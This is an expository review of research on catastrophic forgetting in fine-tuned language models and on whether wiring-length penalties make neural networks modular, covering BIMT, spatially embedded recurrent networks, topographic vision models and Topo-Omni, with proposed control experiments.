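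Common training methods usually do less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions that models answered correctly before further training but wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that many reports of severe forgetting result from training settings chosen only for performance on the new task.

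The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers and rewards the good ones. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from the original model's.

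A model that scores low on an old task may still have the skill. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned four language models on different sequences of tasks. In one sequence, a model's score for counting objects fell to 67 percent of its original value, then rose to 122 percent after two more tasks. Jiang and colleagues also tracked the internal activity that represents a task, and concluded that models forget mainly because they activate the wrong function, rather than because training overwrites the right one.

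With enough further training, the underlying knowledge can disappear as well. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which several expressions have the same meaning. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the rules for forming these expressions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expressions but could still interpret them. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

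The model first stops using the missing expressions because the updates consistently push it away from them, which takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate. It later loses their meaning because random variation between training batches slowly accumulates in the weights. Random steps partly cancel, so this takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a third of the learning rate, the first loss takes about three times as long and the second about nine times as long.

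Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100 of fine-tuning, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. Until then, a little French training immediately restored its ability to write French. Larger code-writing models showed the same pattern only in some cases.

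The survival of an old skill is not evidence that it has its own module. In the artificial language, a missing expression and a retained one with the same meaning produced almost identical internal activity for most of training. The knowledge survived in a shared representation because fine-tuning did not train against it.

Separate representations offer some protection against forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each task uses certain features, or directions in a layer's activity. If a new task activates none of an old task's features, the new task's gradient leaves them unchanged. Forgetting is worst when both tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. But weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks all weights, can weaken even features the new task doesn't use. Luo and colleagues also found that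 strong weight decay made their models lose old representations sooner.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves for a simplified network that fine-tuning on one task can redirect units that belong to another if the two tasks are similar enough. In the networks that Ellefsen and Sandbrink studied, modulatory neurons or gates could prevent this by limiting learning in those units.

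Sequential fine-tuning therefore causes plenty of interference but gives the model little pressure to avoid it. Ellefsen's animals needed their summer knowledge again, and the tasks in Sandbrink's experiments kept returning. In plain fine-tuning the old tasks don't return, so forgetting them doesn't increase the loss. Training on mixed data does penalise errors on the old tasks, and Han and colleagues suggest that interference between tasks explains the modules they report in ordinary language models. But mixed training also lets a model find shared weights that work for several tasks, as in the two-weight example, so it favours separation only where sharing makes the tasks harder to learn or perform together.

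## Does the length of connections matter, or only their number?

Interference puts only weak pressure on a trained network to separate its tasks, so some researchers add stronger pressure by penalizing connections. The simplest version is the L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, so weights that contribute little end up near zero. A locality penalty also gives each unit a position and penalizes long connections more than short ones. Since an L1 penalty already removes connections, the question is what effect penalizing their length adds.

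In simulated evolution, Clune and colleagues obtained modular networks when they penalised only the number of links, and also when they penalised link length with the inputs in random order. But L1 penalises the total size of the weights, not the number of links. For the first output in the two-by-two example, the modular solution (1, 0), the tangled solution (½, ½) and every mixture in between have the same L1 penalty of 1. L1 rules out wasteful solutions such as (3, −2), which has a penalty of 5, but it doesn't favour one link of strength 1 over two of strength ½.

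Penalizing distance breaks this tie. Suppose the link from an output to the nearest input has length 0.1, the link to the other input has length 1.1, and the penalty is length times weight size. The modular solution then has a penalty of 0.1 and the tangled one 0.6. More generally, a unit can't lie next to all of its partners, so each extra partner tends to add a larger penalty than the last. A locality penalty therefore discourages sharing in a way that L1 does not.

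### Brain-inspired modular training

In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) turned the idea into brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), a method for training ordinary neural networks. They start from a symmetry in these networks. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the network's outputs nor the usual penalties. In a brain, the same swap would change the length of the wiring. They conjecture that this difference is why brains are modular and artificial networks mostly aren't.

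The method first places the units in a plane. Each layer is a row of width A, and neighbouring rows are a distance y* apart. The length d of a link is the horizontal distance between its two units plus y*. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ ( Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b| )

where the first sum runs over all weights w and the second over all biases b, the adjustable constants that units add to their inputs. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is 0, all links have the same length and only an L1 penalty remains.

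Every 200 steps or so, the program also swaps the positions of units within a layer. It ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and takes the top 6 in some experiments and the top 30 in others. For each of these, it makes the swap that shortens the wiring most. The units keep their weights, so the network still computes the same function.

Gradient descent can't easily make such a move by itself. Suppose that a signal passes through a badly placed unit while a better-placed unit lies idle. To reroute the signal, training has to grow two new weights, a into the idle unit and b out of it. In a linear network the new path multiplies the signal by a × b, so its benefit grows with the product of the weights, while the penalty on it grows with their sum. When both weights are 0.01, the product is 0.0001 and the sum is 0.02. The penalty then outweighs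 the benefit and shrinks the weights back to zero, even though the finished path would have a smaller penalty than the old one. A swap avoids the stage when both weights are small.

One of the test tasks combines two unrelated formulas:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The network receives all four inputs and must produce both outputs. After 20,000 training steps with BIMT, it had split into two parts with no visible links between them, one for each formula. The program could also swap inputs and outputs, which let it group the inputs for each formula. The average squared error was 0.0052 without a penalty, 0.0079 with L1 and 0.0074 with BIMT. BIMT therefore raised the error by about 40 percent, slightly less than L1 did.

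### How much of the effect comes from L1

Liu and colleagues measured modularity (Q) on eight tasks and averaged it over five runs.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated formulas | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| One formula with an intermediate step | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Separating two half-moon shapes | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
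| Addition modulo 59 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Combining permutations of four objects | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Regression with a tiny transformer | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

BIMT has the highest score in every row, but L1 alone accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the increase on the three formula tasks and on addition, about half on permutations, and little or none on the other three tasks.

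Even the remaining difference may not be due to distance. Sparse networks have a higher Q by chance, as Espinosa-Soto found, and BIMT may penalise weights more heavily than L1. In the formula tasks, A was 2 and y* was 0.1. The average horizontal distance between two random positions is A/3, or about 0.67, so the average penalty per unit of weight is 0.77λ. Setting A to 0 for L1 without changing λ cuts this to 0.1λ, so a fair comparison would need a much larger λ for L1. The errors are also consistent with a heavier penalty. BIMT multiplied the error by about 7 on the formulas with shared terms and by about 11 on the one with an intermediate step, while L1 raised it by half at most. Both BIMT errors remained small, and on handwritten digits accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 98.2 percent.

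In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the distance term and swapping separately and together. The task was to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, which both depend on the same two products. L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules. Adding either distance or swapping made the structure easier to read, and adding both produced two parallel modules. They then deleted the smallest weights from each network. At a given error, networks trained with the distance term needed fewer weights than those trained without it, with or without swapping. Swapping without a distance term should do little more than reorder the units in the diagram, because L1 training doesn't depend on their positions.

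Modules that look separate can work on the same job. In the addition task, the network developed three tree-shaped modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, so all three contributed to the same answers. Liu and colleagues compare this to a vote. The wiring was also sensitive to the initial weights, and random changes of about one millionth in them noticeably changed the pattern of links in the later layers.

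### Functional groups on a grid

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks with 400 hidden units arranged on a 20 × 20 grid. The networks learned 20 cognitive tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a network can reuse the same group of units in several of them.

After training, about 100 units were still important. The researchers grouped these by how much each unit's activity varied in each task, then checked whether members of a group were neighbours. They counted the units with no member of their own group among the eight surrounding positions, and measured how widely each group spread over the grid. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. The groups were as scattered as in the shuffled versions when the network was trained with L1 or no penalty, but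 much more compact with BIMT.

The groups are scattered under L1 because of the symmetry described above. L1 training doesn't depend on a unit's position, so units in the same group end up near each other only by chance. The result shows that a locality penalty arranges groups in space, but a scattered network could be just as modular in its connections. A direct check would be to swap the positions of units in the trained L1 network until its wiring is as short as possible, then compare it with the network trained with the locality penalty.

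*KAN 2.0* (2024) reports a small test of this kind, in which swapping after training exposed modules in an ordinary network on one of two tasks. On the other, it did so only in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which each connection applies a learned function instead of a single weight. So some modules are present without a locality penalty but are hard to see.

Liu, Khona and colleagues also compared how much accuracy each method lost as networks became sparser. On the grid, BIMT had lower error than L1 for the same number of active units or the same total wiring length. That advantage disappeared when they arranged the units in a line, and also when they used a harder set of 84 tasks. The harder set is a more demanding test of modules, because a network can solve the original 20 tasks with units that connect back only to themselves, and those connections have no length. In both cases BIMT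 still produced compact groups, and it did so without losing accuracy relative to L1 at the same sparsity.

### Finding circuits in the trained network

If a locality penalty separates functions, the units responsible for a particular function should be easier to find. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. A circuit here is a small part of a network that can do one job on its own, such as detecting closed loops.

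To find the loop circuit, Nainani's program gave the network an image of a 3, which has no closed loop, and replaced the activity of one unit with its value for an image of an 8. It repeated this for every unit and kept those whose replacement brought the output closest to that for the 8. It found a circuit for straight lines the same way, using pairs such as 9 and 4. The gap in the table measures how far a circuit's raw outputs were from those of the full network, so lower is better.

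| Training method | Gap, loops | Gap, lines | Share of links in circuit, loops | Share of links in circuit, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement in the gap again came from L1. Adding distance more than halved the size of the circuits, but that may be because the penalty was heavier, since Nainani used the standard settings from the original code.

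The scores come from one trained network per method. Nainani tested each network on 50 random samples of images, which shows how much the scores depend on the images but not how much they would vary between training runs. The two L1 networks without a distance term give a rough idea of the variation between runs, because swapping alone should hardly affect training. Their scores differ by 0.39 on loops and 0.31 on lines. BIMT's advantage over L1 is 1.07 on loops, well above that variation, but only 0.05 on lines.

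The practical gains were small. The BIMT loop circuit classified 97.0 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.1 percent for the L1 circuit, and the search for circuits was less than 2 percent faster. Swapping increased the memory needed for training by about half.

### Navigation modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a locality penalty in reinforcement learning. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and controlled an agent in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another was a three-dimensional version of the same task. In the last, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys.

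They changed the penalty on each weight to

log((d − d₀)|w| + 1)

where d₀ is a constant slightly smaller than the shortest link. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two weights of half the size, even when all the lengths are equal, so this penalty favours few links more strongly than L1 does. The program also swapped units, deleted the weakest weights, and continued training without the penalty.

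As the penalty rose, the networks separated into one module for each direction of movement. Swapping placed the coordinates of objects along an axis next to the actions that move the agent along it. In the obstacle worlds the modules eventually had no links to one another. In the key world both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, because both need it. Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play Pong, in which the paddle moves along only one axis, and found a single module.

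The modules were tested by setting all the weights in one of them to a large negative number, which effectively disables it. In a three-dimensional example, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In a key-world example, it reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. The modules were less clearly separated under a weaker penalty, where disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91 percent but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 percent.

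By the time the modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4 percent in the flat obstacle world, 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 percent in the key world. As the penalty increased beyond the point of full separation, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, until they stopped using the obstacles at all. At still higher penalties, performance collapsed. A penalty strong enough to guarantee separate modules can thus remove information that the task requires.

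### Comparisons at matched strength

Soligo and colleagues also trained networks without the distance term and adjusted λ so that both kinds covered a similar range of success rates. This avoids the problem of a heavier overall penalty. They measured how isolated the modules were with the score

I = W_in / (W_in + W_out)

where W_in is the total size of the weights inside a module and W_out is the total size of those that cross its boundary. A second score compared the modules found from the weights with those found from units whose activity varies together.

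At a given success rate, the distance term made the modules more isolated. Fewer links can't explain this, because distance without swapping left the networks with more links. The advantage shrank as the penalty grew, probably because a strong enough penalty on links leaves only isolated pathways wherever the units are. Distance also improved the second score, the match between wiring and activity, but this improvement grew with the penalty. Swapping did not improve the match.

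Too much emphasis on distance, though, produced modules that were highly isolated but matched activity poorly. When Soligo and colleagues set d₀ to the length of the shortest possible link, so that links straight from one layer to the next carried no penalty, the match score never exceeded 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, also kept the penalty's overall strength comparable, by dividing every distance by the current average. Their networks had 128 hidden neurons that exchanged brief pulses and learned to recognise spoken digits. Signals took longer to travel between distant neurons, and training could move the neurons. Over 20 runs per setting, modularity rose steadily as the distance-scaled L1 penalty got stronger, whereas with plain L1 it reached a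 peak and rose no further.

Part of that difference arose because, under the strongest plain L1 penalty, the networks no longer used the connections among their hidden neurons, which left little structure to score. Plain L1 also gave higher values on another measure, the tendency of a neuron's partners to be connected to each other. In most of these networks, distance determined the timing of signals, so it affected what the networks could compute as well as how heavily their connections were penalized.

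Length therefore seems to matter beyond the number of links, but less than pictures of BIMT networks suggest. L1 or a similar penalty often produces much of the separation. Penalizing distance adds the most at moderate penalty strengths, and it can make the wiring match the units' functions more closely. The evidence for this comes mainly from the small navigation networks. Only the distance penalty places related units side by side, which makes a network easier to read but doesn't necessarily change how separate its functions are.

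### Larger networks and a decisive comparison

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The recurrent networks had 400 hidden units, and the only transformer in the original experiments had two layers, one attention head and 32 numbers per token. It learned to infer a multiplier from a single example and apply it to a new number. BIMT raised the transformer's Q from 0.08 with L1 to 0.16, but also more than doubled its small error. Liu and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a large language model with the method, but no one appears to have published such an experiment by late 2026.

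The closest work on transformers uses a spatial layout but does not penalise weights in proportion to the length of the connection. *Topoformer* (2025) arranges the units of a language model's attention layers on a grid and lets them combine signals only from a local neighbourhood. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) maps the activity of a model for images, sound and language onto a two-dimensional sheet and adds a spatial term to the loss.

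Scaling up would not by itself separate the effect of length from that of number. To separate them, an experimenter could train many networks with each penalty and tune λ until both groups had the same accuracy and the same number of remaining links. A third group could use fixed random lengths that correspond to no layout in space. Some links would still be penalised more than others, but the penalty would not favour links between neighbouring units. After training, the program would swap the positions of units in all three groups to shorten the wiring, so that no group looked more modular just because of its layout. If ablation then produced cleaner double dissociations in the networks trained with real distances, the length penalty would have separated the networks' functions as well as affecting where their units were placed.

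## Do spatial constraints create specialised regions or only arrange them?

A locality penalty places related units side by side, much as they are in the cortex, and neuroscientists use similar constraints to explain how the brain's maps form. In the primary visual cortex of primates, the edge orientation that neurons prefer changes smoothly across the surface. Further along the visual pathway, patches of cortex respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. A spatial constraint could produce such a patch by making units specialise that would otherwise respond to a mix of categories, or by gathering specialised units that would have formed anyway.

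Moving the units of a trained network, like the swaps in brain-inspired modular training, changes the map but not the connections, so the network's answers, its Q and the effect of removing any unit stay the same. A spatial constraint has therefore altered the network itself, rather than only arranged its units, if it changes the connections or any of these other properties, though such a change doesn't necessarily create modules.

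### Recurrent networks with positions in space

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent neural networks, in which every neuron has a fixed position in three-dimensional space. Members of the same group studied more of these networks in a follow-up, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity*. Each network has 100 hidden neurons, evenly spaced in a box of 5 × 5 × 4. Training minimises

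task error + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Brain-inspired modular training also multiplies weights by distance, but it has no counterpart to cᵢⱼ. This factor is the communicability of the two neurons, a measure of how easily signals pass between them over all possible routes.

To calculate it, divide each weight by √(sᵢsⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the total weights of the two neurons' links, and call the resulting matrix M. Then

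C = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

M² counts routes of two links, M³ counts routes of three, and the growing divisors make longer routes matter less. In a chain of three neurons, A–B–C, with equal weights, communicability is 0.83 between A and B and 0.27 between A and C, which have no direct link but can signal through B. The penalty is heaviest on strong, long links between neurons that communicate well.

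The task requires a simple inference. A goal appears in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps and then disappears. After a pause of 10 steps, two options appear for another 20 steps, and the network must pick the one closer to the goal. To do this, it has to remember the goal and combine it with the options.

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that the 2023 networks became sparse and modular and developed small-world wiring while still performing well. In a small-world network, most links are local, but a few shortcuts keep any unit within a few steps of any other. According to Sheeran and colleagues, activity also formed organised patterns in space, and neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that a single neuron responds to several aspects of a task at once. Mixed selectivity is common in real brains, but it means that groups in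 the wiring need not do separate jobs.

### Which modular networks appear

In the follow-up, Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the inference task with each type of penalty, raising γ gradually across the set. They also trained 100 spiking networks per penalty, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits in English and German. The main control was a plain L1 penalty. Of two other controls, one used distance alone and the other used communicability alone. They analysed only the networks that exceeded 90 percent accuracy on the inference task, or 45 percent on the digits, where guessing gives 5 percent.

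On both tasks, the full penalty led to a higher Q than L1 did. The networks also differed in entropy, which here measures how evenly a neuron's weight is spread over its links. A neuron with eight equal links has an entropy of 3 bits, and one with two equal links has 1 bit. Among the spatial networks, those with a higher Q had a lower entropy. Some L1 networks were modular too, but these had high entropy. Penalising distance alone gave the lowest entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that L1 allows many kinds of modular network, while the spatial penalty confines training to a small subset in which a few short links carry most of the weight.

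The constraint also changed the networks' dynamics. Distance is the same in both directions, so the weights from i to j and from j to i became more alike. A symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of the spatial networks moved towards the real axis as γ rose. They were also more varied than those of the L1 networks, although their largest eigenvalue was smaller.

Q, entropy and eigenvalues stay the same when neurons swap places, so the penalty did more than arrange them. But sparseness may again explain part of the rise in Q, because the comparison did not match the networks for number of links. These measures also do not show a division of labour. Each network learned only one task, and Sheeran and colleagues did not ablate any modules.

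Recurrent networks can divide their work even when their units have no spatial positions. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) cites earlier studies of networks that learned many tasks, in which damage to one module disrupted only a related set of tasks. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that specialised groups of units formed without any anatomical constraint in networks whose behaviour had to depend on context. These groups appeared only when the input was low-dimensional (varied in few independent ways). They also identified conditions under which the modules are separate subspaces instead of separate groups of units.

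Networks with the geometry of a real brain offer some evidence that positions matter for function. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded networks predicted brain activity measured by functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. The prediction depended on placing brain regions in their true positions, and a general tendency of neighbours to behave alike could not fully explain it. This is partly a test of arrangement, because a network without positions is unlikely to produce the right activity in the right region. The same study reports that brain geometry also helped the networks learn, which is harder to explain by arrangement alone. *Harnessing cortical geometry* goes further by building recurrent networks from the measured positions, wiring and activity of neurons in a piece of mouse cortex.

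### Vision models on a sheet

Deep vision models with a spatial layout usually place their units on a flat sheet, like the cortex. Some are trained with a reward for similar responses to the same images in nearby units, and others with a penalty for differences between neighbouring units' weights. Both are substitutes for a wiring cost. The assumption is that units with similar responses tend to need connections with one another, so placing them together reduces the length of wiring.

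Models that restrict the connections themselves, such as *Topoformer*, test the wiring explanation more directly. Qian and colleagues reported in 2026 that local connections between units in the same layer are enough to produce cortex-like maps in deep networks.

The difference between creating specialised regions and arranging them affects what we can conclude from a map. A model trained to make neighbouring units respond alike will almost inevitably develop patches of similar units, so those patches are weak evidence about what causes patches in the brain. It is more informative to check which patches appear and whether the spatial constraint changes anything besides the map.

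### Letting neighbouring weights differ, but not too much

The standard network for images, the convolutional network, applies the same feature detectors everywhere, so a unit that looks at the corner of an image has exactly the same weights as one that looks at the centre. This weight sharing makes learning efficient, but a brain has no way to copy weights from neuron to neuron. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, removed it. In their all-topographic networks each unit learns its own weights, and a penalty keeps neighbours similar. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of the same work, define this penalty as the average over a layer of

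(α/2) × [ D(wᵢ,ⱼ , wᵢ,ⱼ₊₁) + D(wᵢ,ⱼ , wᵢ₊₁,ⱼ) ]

Here wᵢ,ⱼ lists the incoming weights of the unit in row i and column j, and D is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a D of 0.2. Doubling all the weights of one unit leaves D unchanged, so unlike L1, this penalty doesn't tend to remove connections.

The networks learned to sort photographs into 565 categories. With the penalty, the first layer developed a smooth map of edge orientations, including pinwheels, which are points where all orientations meet and are also found in real visual cortex. In the last layer, units that preferred faces, places or tools formed patches, and a larger α made the patches larger. Without the penalty, the preferences were scattered, so natural images alone don't produce the maps.

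Lu and colleagues compared five networks of each type on several measures that don't depend on the map.

| Measure | Convolutional | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.2% | 36.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| Energy use, relative to α = 0 | 10.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Match with people's accuracy across the visual field | 0.096 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.306 | 0.333 |
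| Match with differences between objects | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.153 |
| Accuracy after losing units in uniform areas | not tested | 25.7% | 30.5% | 29.1% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy after losing units in varied areas | not tested | 32.1% | 21.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from giving up weight sharing, which lowered the score by 6.3 points. The smoothness penalty lowered it by another 0.9 to 2.4 points, but it also reduced energy use, estimated from the size of each unit's input and output, and this reduction grew with α.

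The two rows on human behaviour come from an experiment in which 30 people identified objects that flashed for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 places on a screen. People recognise objects better in some places than in others, and the best places depend on the object. A perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.87 on the overall pattern and 0.67 on the differences between objects, so all the networks are far from matching human behaviour. At α = 10, about two thirds of the improvement over convolutional networks on the overall pattern came from dropping weight sharing, while most of the improvement on the differences between objects came from the smoothness penalty.

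The penalty changed behaviour, but a further result casts doubt on whether the map caused the change. Lu and colleagues also trained networks at α = 10 without category labels, using a method that teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. These networks developed similar maps, with patches for faces, places and tools, but their match with the human differences between objects was −0.014, no better than chance. The method alters its training images much more heavily than training with labels does, which may have removed information about where objects usually appear. Still, a smooth map was not enough to produce this part of human behaviour.

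For the last two rows of the table, Lu and colleagues disabled a quarter of the units, choosing areas where neighbouring units preferred either similar or varied orientations. In the smooth networks, losing varied areas did far more damage than losing similar ones. The varied areas lay mostly in the centre, where the subject of a photograph tends to appear. When the researchers shifted every training image towards the bottom right, the varied area shifted as well.

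Uniform areas contain many near-copies of the same detector, so the network can work without some of them. This redundancy changes how the network uses its units, but it doesn't divide the network into parts with different jobs. A test for division of labour would be to disable the face patch and the place patch in turn and see whether each loss affects only that patch's category.

### A map for sight, sound and language

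Badr AlKhamissi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues came closer to this test with Topo-Omni, described in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes video, sound and text, and placed the units of all its layers on a single sheet. The parts for vision and hearing lie side by side, with the language part above them.

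The spatial term rewards nearby units for responding alike. For pairs of units within small neighbourhoods, it compares rᵢⱼ, the correlation between their activity, with their closeness, pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + distance). The penalty is

½ × [1 − corr(r, p)]

It is 0 if similarity rises in exact proportion to closeness, ½ if the two are unrelated, and 1 if the relationship is reversed. Training used 4,364 videos and treated the original model's captions as the correct answers, so the task part of the loss kept the model's behaviour close to the original's.

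The way units get their positions makes it easy to add a map without changing anything else. After each layer, a square matrix W turns the layer's activity a into activity on the sheet, Wa. Another matrix then undoes the step before the next layer. As long as W is invertible,

W⁻¹Wa = a

and the model's answers are the same whatever W is. Training can therefore reduce the spatial penalty by choosing a better W, while the rest of the model carries on as before.

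The results suggest that the spatial constraint mostly arranged specialised units rather than creating them. The sheet developed patches for faces, places, objects, bodies and written words, for speech and voices, and for language, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's thoughts. A control model, fine-tuned on the same videos without the spatial term, had selective units in similar numbers and of similar strength, but they were scattered. Ordinary vision networks also contain face and object units, so the patches probably consist of specialised units that the original model already had.

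Some of these patches resemble human brain regions more closely than others. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured responses to ten kinds of video and sound in the model and in six people. The correlation between the model's face patch and the human face area was 0.88, and the correlation for objects was 0.89. The correlations for places (0.63), words (0.61) and bodies (0.38) were not statistically significant. The model had smooth maps of the visual field but no clear pinwheels.

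The spatial term made no difference to the match. On a rank-based version of this comparison, which also included speech, the average correlation was 0.51 with it and 0.49 without it. The two models' scores for predicting brain responses to photographs differed by at most 0.005 in each of twelve visual regions. The two models were 43.8 and 43.7 percent accurate on a test that combines images, sound and text. Earlier models with spatial terms had sometimes lost accuracy or predicted brain activity less well, so adding a map without measurably worsening either is progress, but the map also brought no measurable benefit on these tests.

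The strongest evidence that Topo-Omni's patches have separate functions comes from interventions. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the units in the vision part, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces, while its scores for bodies, scenes and objects were largely unchanged. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories hardly affected face identification. This is only part of a double dissociation, which would also require evidence that suppressing the scene units impairs the model's ability to identify scenes.

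The intervention pushed the chosen units away from their average response to faces and towards their response to everything else, rather than simply ablating them. This directly counteracts the model's evidence for a face, so some loss of face recognition is unsurprising. More importantly, AlKhamissi and colleagues report these interventions only for the model with the map, and they acknowledge that researchers can also suppress selective units in models without one. The result therefore shows that the patches matter, but not that the spatial term is the reason.

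Topo-Omni also helped identify two possible new regions in the human brain, one responding to animals and one to natural landscapes, both mostly in the prefrontal cortex. The method grouped video clips by meaning and searched for groups that produced selective activity. It also works with a model that has no map. The main animal clips all came from one film and the main landscape clips from another, so the brain responses might reflect something else about those films.

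### Sharp modules from a smooth gradient

In the models so far, training produces the specialists and a spatial term influences their positions or weights. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) describe a process in which spatial interactions create the modules themselves. Their main example is grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its location. Each grid cell fires when the animal reaches any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells fall into a few discrete modules, each with its own lattice spacing, and *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (2018) puts the ratio between one module's spacing and the next at 1.2 to 2.0.

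These jumps are puzzling because the known properties of the cells, such as how quickly they respond, change gradually along the tissue. Khona and colleagues propose that interactions between nearby cells favour a few particular spacings, and that the gradual change in cell properties shifts the cells from one of these spacings to the next. They call this peak selection.

Suppose the local interactions favour spacings of 30, 42 and 60 centimetres, and the gradient favours a spacing that rises steadily from 30 to 60. As a simplification, assume each stretch of tissue settles on whichever of the three is closest to the gradient's value. The spacing then stays at 30 until that value passes 36, jumps to 42, and jumps to 60 once the value passes 51. This produces three modules with sharp boundaries, although nothing in the cells themselves changes abruptly.

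This example also suggests why the number of modules need not depend on brain size. If a larger brain stretches the same gradient over a longer distance, each module becomes longer but there are still three. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports this constant number as one of the main findings. It also reports a testable prediction that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the boundary between two modules. The researchers apply the same principle to ecosystems, where species can form distinct communities along a gradual change in temperature or rainfall.

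The 2018 model produced discrete grid modules in a related way. In it, the distance over which cells inhibit one another grows smoothly along the tissue, and excitatory links run along the same axis. Inhibition favours a grid spacing that changes continuously along the tissue, while excitation pulls neighbouring stretches towards a common spacing, so the spacing ends up changing in steps.

In this model, spatial constraints do more than arrange modules, because without local interactions the cells would form a continuum with no separate modules. However, the modules all do the same kind of work at different scales. The model explains how a boundary can form between two populations, but not why one would come to process faces and the other places. It also describes how tissue organises itself, with no task to learn and no penalty on wiring.

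### An experiment to separate creation from arrangement

Topo-Omni can't show whether spatial constraints create specialised regions, because the original model had finished its main training before a spatial map was added. A better experiment would train networks from scratch on several tasks, such as recognising faces, places and written words. It would compare networks that have no spatial term with networks whose units have positions on a sheet and are penalised for differing from their neighbours.

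A further set of networks would have the same penalty but no sheet. The experimenter would give each unit as many partners as a unit on the sheet has neighbours, but would choose them at random. On a sheet, a unit's neighbours are mostly close to one another, whereas random partners are usually not partners of each other. These networks would be under the same pressure to make units similar, but without any spatial layout. The work on all-topographic networks does not include this comparison.

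After training, the experimenter would adjust for differences in accuracy and ignore the units' positions. In each network, she would use one set of images to find the units that matter most for faces. She would then switch off the same number of these units in every network and measure how much performance drops on new images, both for faces and for the other tasks. She would repeat this for places and words, and should also test subspaces.

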